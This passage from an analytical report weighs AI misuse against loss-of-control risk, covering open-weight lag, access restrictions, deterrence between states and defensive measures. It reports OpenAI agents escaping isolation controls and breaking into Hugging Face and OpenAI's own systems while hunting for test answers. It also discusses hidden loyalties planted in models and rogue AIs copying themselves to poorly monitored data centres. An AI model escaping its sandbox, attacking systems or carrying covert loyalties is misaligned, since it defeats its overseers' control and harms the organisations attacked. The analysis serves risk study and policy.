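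A foreign government or a dishonest engineer might do better to leave the model where it is and secretly make it loyal to them. The company would then keep paying for the chips and selling the system to customers while somebody else controlled it.

The public can get copies of a model when its developer releases it as open-weight. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Hacking ability matters more for misuse, and in July the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months in that area. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer estimate for hacking, from October.

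| Estimate | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, for models released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI got its range from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In AISI's simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

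CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. This gap is consistent with a lag of a few months, because closed models had improved a great deal in that time.

A lag in months can be a misleading measure of how far open models trail closed ones. It counts back only to the date when a closed model first reached the open model's score, regardless of how far the best closed model has advanced since. Epoch's general estimate of the lag corresponded to a gap of 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

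If AISI's range applied to Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, an open-weight model of similar hacking ability would have arrived between August and November. But AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat Mythos's jump in ability. A company's leaders are also further ahead of the public than these figures show, because companies use new models internally before releasing them. If leaders had a model three months before its release, and an open-weight equivalent came five months after release, they would be eight months ahead of the public. Eight months will be a larger advantage if AI research accelerates.

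An open release can't be undone. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model, but anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards and run it in private. Running it may also be cheap. AISI's longest runs cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, which performed worse on the simulated network.

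Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, a later model in the same series, could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, which many small groups could afford.

When everyone has a copy, nobody controls the system as a whole. One group then has a harder time dominating, but it also becomes easier for many groups to do harm. Public access therefore fits a version of the misuse scenario in which the danger comes from many attackers with limited aims. It would give the public control of a superintelligence only if ordinary users could control one, and Alexander doubted that even the best engineers could.

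### Guarding the strongest models

Companies have tried to keep dangerous abilities from attackers by restricting access. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. OpenAI sold GPT-6 Astra much more widely, but the public version refuses requests for advanced hacking, its most dangerous skill, and OpenAI limited the full abilities to a small group.

Restricted release gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good model. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a spike in publicly disclosed software flaws after Mythos appeared, and signs that AI was finding them at scale. The spike is encouraging because people usually disclose flaws so that someone can fix them. But AISI estimates that defenders may have only four to seven months before attackers can download a similar model, and a hospital or government office can take longer than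 that to update its computers.

Restricting outsiders' access to the system makes abuse or a leak less likely, but it also concentrates power in the people who decide who gets access, and could make the worst incident much more serious. Suppose each person with full access has an independent 1% chance of abusing or leaking the system in a given year. If only one person has access, the chance of an incident that year is 1%, but nobody else has an equally good system to oppose that person with. If 100 people have access, the chance that at least one abuses or leaks it is 63%, but the others can respond.

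Forethought distinguishes the risk of a coup from the risk that dangerous abilities spread to terrorists or foreign enemies. It strongly recommends against giving a single actor exclusive access, and it warns that banning everyone from using an ability can also leave one person with exclusive access if that person gets around the ban. It would set different rules for different abilities, sharing strategic advice widely, giving hacking tools first to the people who secure critical systems, and keeping military research restricted but supervised by several government bodies.

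Requiring several people to approve each use helps with both risks. If three members of a five-person panel had to agree, and each had an independent 1% chance of being willing to abuse the system, the chance that at least three would be willing is about one in 100,000. However, the members wouldn't be independent if the chief executive had appointed all five, and the leaders such a rule is meant to restrain are the people most likely to be able to defeat it.

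The restrictions on Mythos Preview and Astra left Anthropic and OpenAI to choose who got access. Sharing a model with several outside organisations is safer than keeping it entirely inside the company, but a list of approved customers doesn't show which executives can use the model without safeguards. Government oversight also has a gap. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework covers cyber-risk reviews of certain closed frontier models but reportedly doesn't yet cover open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release.

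### An attack that nobody ordered

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026 with no malicious user behind the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and the one mainly responsible was an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

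The agents were looking for answers that would help them pass the test. OpenAI said the agents had no malicious intent. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things", and that it was mapping out what it could do and behaving somewhat cautiously.

OpenAI could have acted sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the behaviour emerged more than two months before the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI concluded that its alignment had failed as much as its security. Two independent research firms, METR and Redwood Research, also analysed the incident,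 but OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). The public account of the earlier warning signs therefore relies heavily on OpenAI.

The incident doesn't fit either scenario neatly. No person intended the harm, but the models were carrying out a task that OpenAI had set, and there was no sign that they were trying to rule anyone. OpenAI owned the models, chose the test and had the authority to stop it, but for a time the company didn't control what the models did.

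This should discourage anyone planning to seize power. They would probably also want a model with few safeguards, and would have to trust it with a much more complicated task than a test. But a less careful leader might take the risk, and the AI might then attack someone the leader had hoped to leave alone. The victim couldn't easily tell whether anyone had ordered the attack. If AI agents from an American company broke into a Chinese government network, Chinese officials might reasonably suspect the US government.

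The incident also gave supporters of open-weight models an argument. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, calls this overstated, because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both points can be true, since open-weight models can help a technically skilled company defend itself and still leave less capable organisations worse off.

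### Dominance, extinction or replacement

Experts' expectations about who will control the decisive system depend on how powerful they think AI will become and whether they think people can direct it. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues sort these expectations into three groups.

| Doctrine | How powerful will AI become? | Who is in control? |
|---|---|---|
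| Dominance | Superintelligence arrives soon and gives its first owner a decisive strategic advantage | The first state or group to build it |
| Extinction | Superintelligence arrives soon | The AI, which probably destroys humanity or permanently disempowers it |
| Replacement | AI takes over many human tasks, usually more slowly, without overturning the political order | People, through existing states and markets |

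The dominance and extinction doctrines both hold that AI will accelerate its own development and that nobody could control a superintelligence built before the alignment problem was solved. They differ on whether somebody will solve it in time. Alexander's essay is close to the extinction doctrine, but his exception for a fast takeoff with a well-behaved AI is close to the dominance doctrine.

A state that won the race might not stay in control of its own AI. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence within the winning state overthrows its government. An engineer or a foreign hacker might do this by giving the system a hidden loyalty. Forethought's question about which people inside a country would give the orders therefore applies to the dominance doctrine too.

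The misuse view, which expects a limited system to let a small group seize a country or an arsenal, doesn't fit neatly into the classification. It agrees with the dominance doctrine that the winner would be human, but that doctrine usually assumes a superintelligence. It agrees with the replacement doctrine that the AI would be limited, but that doctrine assumes nobody can use such AI to take over the world.

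The paper acknowledges that many experts don't fit one doctrine. It treats Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as a clear example of the dominance doctrine, Yudkowsky as an example of the extinction doctrine, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun as an example of the replacement doctrine. But it draws on Amodei's writing for both dominance and replacement, and quotes his estimate of a 10% to 25% risk of catastrophe, including from deliberate misuse. Its authors work for ControlAI and Conjecture, organisations that warn about superintelligence, and another group might have drawn the boundaries differently.

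Mitre warned that beliefs about AI could lead states to act pre-emptively, and the danger is greater if rivals hold different doctrines. If a government that fears dominance takes extreme measures, a rival that believes in replacement and thinks it is only developing its economy will see them as unprovoked aggression.

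## How do the risks compare, and do they call for the same precautions?

Governments that disagree about the future of AI could still cooperate if the same precautions worked against both a superintelligence and people misusing a more limited system. Some precautions do, but others reduce one danger and make another worse.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers into four groups by cause. In malicious use, people do harm on purpose. In an AI race, competition pushes companies and armies to use unsafe systems or hand control to them. Organisational risks are accidents and leaks at the developers, and rogue AIs are systems that pursue goals against human interests. The misuse scenario falls under malicious use and the superintelligence scenario under rogue AIs, but races and careless organisations make both worse. A company in a hurry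 may fail to notice someone stealing its model, and may also build a system it can't control.

One person can also cause both kinds of disaster at once. A month after OpenAI released GPT-4, someone used an open-source project to turn it into an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. The agent looked up nuclear weapons and posted tweets, but achieved nothing. If a far more capable agent caused a disaster this way, it would begin as misuse, and the agent's creator would also have given up control of it on purpose.

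### Scale, recovery and likelihood

If terrorists released a disease that killed half of the world's population, about four billion people would survive, more than were alive in 1970. They would still have farmland, libraries and machines, and the terrorists would probably have little power to stop them from rebuilding. A lasting dictatorship or an uncontrolled superintelligence would still be there, with superior means, to defeat every attempt at recovery. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that totalitarian regimes have often fallen at moments of weakness, such as the death of the dictator. A regime run largely by AI might have no such moments. They therefore count a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, one from which humanity can't recover, even if nobody dies in it.

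In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Samuel Martin scored several misuse scenarios out of ten for likelihood and severity. The likelihood scores assume a world that already uses AI almost everywhere. A severity score of ten means the scenario would certainly cause an existential catastrophe.

| Scenario | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|
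| Small groups get cheap, highly destructive weapons | 5 | 8 |
| A totalitarian state conquers the world | 2 | 6 |
| A totalitarian ideology spreads through trade and persuasion | 3 | 5 |
| Companies rush unreliable AI into every part of life | 7 | 2 |

Martin based the scores on initial intuition, so they show little more than how he ranks the dangers. He considers war the biggest threat overall. He rates its plausibility as moderate, but there are clear ways for a war to escalate to mass destruction, and wars have done so before.

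The table gives mass terrorism a higher severity score than world conquest, which seems to contradict the argument about recovery. Martin doubts that a world dictatorship would be complete, since some dissent would survive. He thinks a bad enough attack, on the other hand, could leave society unable to stop the weapons from spreading. Anyone who tried to rebuild would then face the same cheap weapons, perhaps for ever. But he also writes that few people want to kill everyone, and that a single attack by a poorly equipped group probably wouldn't cause extinction. Terrorism's score of eight therefore makes sense only if the survivors would find it very hard to get rid of the weapons or defend themselves against them.

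Evidence about likelihood is even thinner. Martin cites a survey by Clarke and others that asked researchers for the probabilities of several AI disasters. Going by the medians, about 40% of the probability went to war, misuse and scenarios the survey hadn't listed, and the rest went to various kinds of AI takeover. But the median researcher rated their confidence at only two out of seven.

Martin argues that misuse is the main worry only if two assumptions hold. The first is that AI advances slowly enough for people to have dangerous systems for years before AI replaces people as the main actors. The second is that those systems mostly do what their users want. He saw some early evidence for both, since companies were already selling general-purpose tools that showed no substantial tendency to seek power. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face makes the second assumption look weaker.

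### How long would outsiders have?

A simple model shows why the speed of progress matters. It is an illustration invented here, and its numbers are not estimates. Exposure is the time from when outsiders obtain a dangerous limited system to when superintelligence arrives. Let *h* be the chance that outsiders cause a catastrophe with the system in any one year, and *T* the exposure in years. Then

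chance of a catastrophe caused by outsiders = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

If *h* is 2%, the chance is 5.9% over three years of exposure and about 1% over six months. Suppose also that outsiders get the system six months after its developer does, which is roughly how far open-weight models have recently lagged in hacking.

| Time from first dangerous system to superintelligence | Exposure to outsiders | Chance of a catastrophe caused by outsiders | Time insiders have the system |
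|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 years | 3 years | 5.9% | 3.5 years |
| 1 year | 6 months | 1.0% | 1 year |
| 6 months | None | 0% | 6 months |

A faster takeoff protects people from outsiders much more than from insiders. A chief executive or president has access from the start, so they have some time to plan a coup even in the bottom row. If anyone can control the superintelligence that follows, the same insiders are likely to be the first to do so.

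A faster takeoff also gives researchers less time to solve misalignment. Shortening the takeoff from 3.5 years to one year lowers the risk from outsiders by almost five percentage points. If the chance of losing control of the superintelligence would be 10% after the longer takeoff, the shorter one lowers the overall risk of catastrophe only if that chance stays below about 14%.

That comparison treats both disasters as equally bad. If survivors recovered from nine out of ten catastrophes caused by outsiders, the faster takeoff would lower the chance of a permanent catastrophe only if it raised the chance of losing control by less than half a percentage point. The case for hurrying to superintelligence to escape misuse therefore weakens as recovery seems more likely.

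The model holds the yearly chance constant, but the chance would change as both attackers and defenders got better AI. If defenders halved it every year, the total chance over three years would be 3.5%. If it doubled every year as better systems reached more people, the total would be 13%. The model also leaves out that a catastrophe could delay superintelligence or leave institutions too weak to handle it well. And it counts no risk from the old systems once superintelligence arrives, which would be right only if somebody used superintelligence to prevent attacks, or if it had already caused something worse.

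### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom examines what could happen if a technology made exposure permanent. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people can't put a drawn ball back. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and large factories. Bostrom argues that cities might not have survived if anyone could have made one at home.

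The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes in secret, the world can't reliably stop states from acting against the common interest, and people's motives vary so much that a few people would use almost any weapon. An AI system that let any small group build a weapon of mass destruction would be a "black ball", a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that invents it.

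Ordinary policing would not be enough. If a million people could use such a system to devastate the world, and one in 100,000 of them tried each year, there would be ten attempts a year. Police who stopped 99% of them would still miss about one every ten years. Bostrom therefore considers policing thorough enough to stop almost every attempt in advance, which might mean constant surveillance of everyone. He also considers a global authority strong enough to restrain states. He presents both as what a vulnerable world would need, and accepts that they carry their own risks.

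The surveillance could itself lead to a permanent dictatorship. In one of Martin's stories, an alliance of democracies sets up a "necessary temporary surveillance state" after a series of terrorist attacks and never dismantles it. This could happen even without malicious leaders, because outsiders would find it hard to tell how much surveillance the threat justified. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise warn that governments could overcorrect for terrorism and entrench a totalitarian regime. Governments might then cause an irreversible disaster while trying to prevent one that people could survive.

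Martin also questions whether the world is that vulnerable. Governments might restrict an obviously dangerous ability early, defenders have more resources than terrorists, and good emergency services can limit the damage from an attack. The hypothesis is still useful because it identifies what would justify such extreme measures, namely a weapon that many people can make and nobody can defend against. So far no AI system has given ordinary people such a weapon.

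### Sabotage between states

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, are more concerned with states than with individuals. They expect that if a state tries to dominate the world through AI, its rivals will sabotage the attempt before it succeeds, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but states would disable a dangerous project in advance rather than retaliate after an attack. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centres.

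The proposal would make this situation safer by having rivals tell each other which activities they won't tolerate, agree on ways to check for them, and build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) suggests setting the limit at AI that does AI research entirely by itself. The strategy relies on other measures against terrorists, mainly keeping dangerous systems and chips out of their hands.

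The main weakness of deterrence is that states can't reliably see how far their rivals have got. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold writes that American officials might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and attack for no good reason, or miss a new algorithm and do nothing until it was too late. Rivals can see chips and data centres but not better algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that had cost much less than comparable American ones. Spying also makes rivals more nervous, because an agent who measures a project's progress can steal its secrets too.

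METR's researchers had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, but could give only a wide range for how much the company's research had accelerated. A foreign intelligence service would usually have less information and might have to decide within days.

Rapid AI progress would make the problem worse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that states would have to detect a rival's project and respond before it could secretly advance from the permitted level to a dangerous one. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence. They also argue that poor intelligence about rivals and sudden breakthroughs would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This second argument is a fair objection to an unrestricted race, but it doesn't show that the threat of sabotage would work.

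Researchers at RAND raised another objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja report. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or rivals sabotage it, so it has little more to lose by trying, and it might succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting a project from sabotage would take money and time away from research and reveal the state's intentions. These burdens would slow a determined government more than deter it.

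*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that it would probably be temporary because chips and algorithms keep improving. The paper finds a higher risk of escalation both under deterrence and in an open race. It also says rivals might train AI systems to favour their own side and police the other, which could encourage the systems to seek power. If so, a measure meant to stop one state from dominating could increase the risk of losing control of AI.

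Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's "rideout" strategy also relies on resilience. A resilient country has less reason to attack on weak evidence, because it expects to survive if waiting proves to be a mistake. But if a rival's superintelligence could win within days, waiting would be as dangerous as MAIM's supporters believe.

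### Tools instead of superintelligence

Aguirre would rather nobody built a superintelligence. In *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that the greatest danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. Developers could still build AI with one or two of these properties, such as a highly intelligent but narrow program for designing drugs, or a general assistant that leaves decisions to people. He thinks such tools could provide most of what people want from AI. To enforce this limit, he proposes that governments track large amounts of computing power, cap how much anyone can use to train or run a single system, and make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three.

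Aguirre's proposed limit directly addresses the risk from superintelligence, but it does much less about misuse, since Karnofsky's would-be dictator needed only advice. The limit could even prolong the period in which people are exposed to misuse. In the model above, a constant yearly chance of 2% adds up to 64% over 50 years without superintelligence. But if defences improved enough to cut that chance by a fifth every year, the total would stay below 10% no matter how long the limit lasted. Aguirre's proposal therefore depends heavily on steady progress in defence, which his tools could help with.

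The limit would also be hard to enforce. Tallinn's short loop turns an AI adviser into an agent by asking it for the next step and carrying that step out. GPT-6 Astra already combines broad knowledge with the ability to work by itself for many hours, so governments would have to decide which products already on sale exceed the limit. As algorithms improve, a fixed cap on computing power also allows increasingly capable systems.

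Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also object to a voluntary moratorium because armies want the abilities that would trigger it, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage could give states a reason to accept inspections, and that inspections could later support an enforceable agreement. Mutual sabotage might then lead to a ban like Aguirre's, if the states got through the earlier stages without a war.

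### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise behind such bans. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products, and changing how organisations work, which is much slower than the other two. Safety rules slow adoption most where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to control advanced AI largely through familiar methods, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access.

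They argue that the best defences against misuse usually lie outside the model. A model asked to write a marketing email can't tell whether the email is for a fraud, but the recipient's email filter has more evidence. They therefore favour resilience, including better cybersecurity, stronger public institutions and broad access to AI for defenders. They oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because these concentrate power and create single points of failure. For example, one leak can defeat a defence that relies entirely on secrecy.

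Events in 2026 support parts of this argument. Hugging Face used an open-weight model to help defend itself, and AI has been adopted slowly in military nuclear work. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for rapid progress in the laboratory and expect the delay to come afterwards, as the technology spreads, so METR's finding that research at Anthropic had sped up doesn't directly refute them. But a hacking tool can spread faster than most technologies, because its user doesn't have to retrain a workforce or get a licence.

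The most serious objection is that resilience requires people to survive the first failures and learn from them. People can do this after fraud, computer viruses and most terrorist attacks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that people would get only one chance if they lost control of a superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that scenario very speculative and warn that drastic action against it could itself cause harm. Whether resilience is enough therefore depends on whether AI can gain decisive power before organisations have time to adapt.

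The case for resilience holds even if AI isn't a normal technology. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, Jackson (2026) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that accidents are a normal part of complex technological systems. He argues that in the long run a country benefits from AI only to the extent that its gains exceed the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that loses the race to advanced AI could therefore overtake the winner later by coping better with the damage. Jackson concludes that resilience matters more as the risks become more severe and spread more easily between systems, so people who expect worse risks than Narayanan and Kapoor do have even more reason to invest in it.

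### Which measures serve both pictures?

A measure can affect outsiders, insiders and the AI itself differently.

| Measure | Attacks by outsiders | Seizure of power by insiders | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make AI obey whoever uses it | Worse | Worse | Better |
| Make AI refuse clearly unlawful orders | Better | Better | Better, if the training works |
| Protect models from theft | Better | Little effect | Better: fewer reckless owners |
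| Give only a few people access | Better | Worse | Somewhat better |
| Repair software and detect outbreaks early | Better | Somewhat better | Better against limited AI |
| Ban superintelligence but allow tools | Longer exposure | Mixed | Better |
| Watch everyone constantly | Better | Much worse | Somewhat better |

Alignment research appears in the table twice because its effect depends on what researchers align the AI with. Methods that make a system reliably refuse to help with a coup or a massacre protect against misuse too, but methods that only make it obedient are as useful to a plotter as to anyone else. Both depend on being able to give an AI the goals its developers intend, so the research is valuable in either scenario, but somebody still has to decide which orders the system should refuse. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* recommends that at least 30% of an AI company's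 research scientists work on safety. When Hendrycks and his co-authors wrote it, researchers published about fifty papers on making AI more capable for every one on making it safe.

Protection from theft is probably the least controversial measure. It keeps a dangerous model away from terrorists and a near-superintelligence away from someone who would skip the safety tests. The same paper suggests that AI companies may eventually have to match or exceed the security of the best intelligence agencies. Protection from theft doesn't stop people with authorized access, so it needs to be combined with separation of duties, which means that no one can train, change or release a model alone. That rule makes it harder to plant a secret loyalty in a model and gives more people a chance to notice when a model behaves strangely.

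Better defences help against both risks because a rogue AI might use some of the same means as a terrorist. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside suggest that it could steal money through cyberattacks, threaten people with a disease or copy itself to poorly monitored data centres. Secure computers and early detection of outbreaks would make all of this harder. These defences might only delay a superintelligence, since it could look for a method nobody had prepared for.

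The conflict is sharpest for guarded access and surveillance, which protect against outsiders by giving power to insiders. Turchin's plan to police the world with narrow AI would do the same on a much larger scale. A government that restricts a model to a small group would therefore need to set up independent oversight at the same time, because a group that already has exclusive use of the strongest AI has little reason to accept oversight.

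Delay also has mixed effects. It gives researchers more time to solve misalignment and defenders more time to repair their systems, but terrorists can keep using the limited systems that already exist. If a pause stops only the largest training runs while open-weight models continue to improve, exposure to misuse grows even though superintelligence is further away. A pause is much more useful if governments use it to strengthen defences and also restrict the release of new models with dangerous skills.
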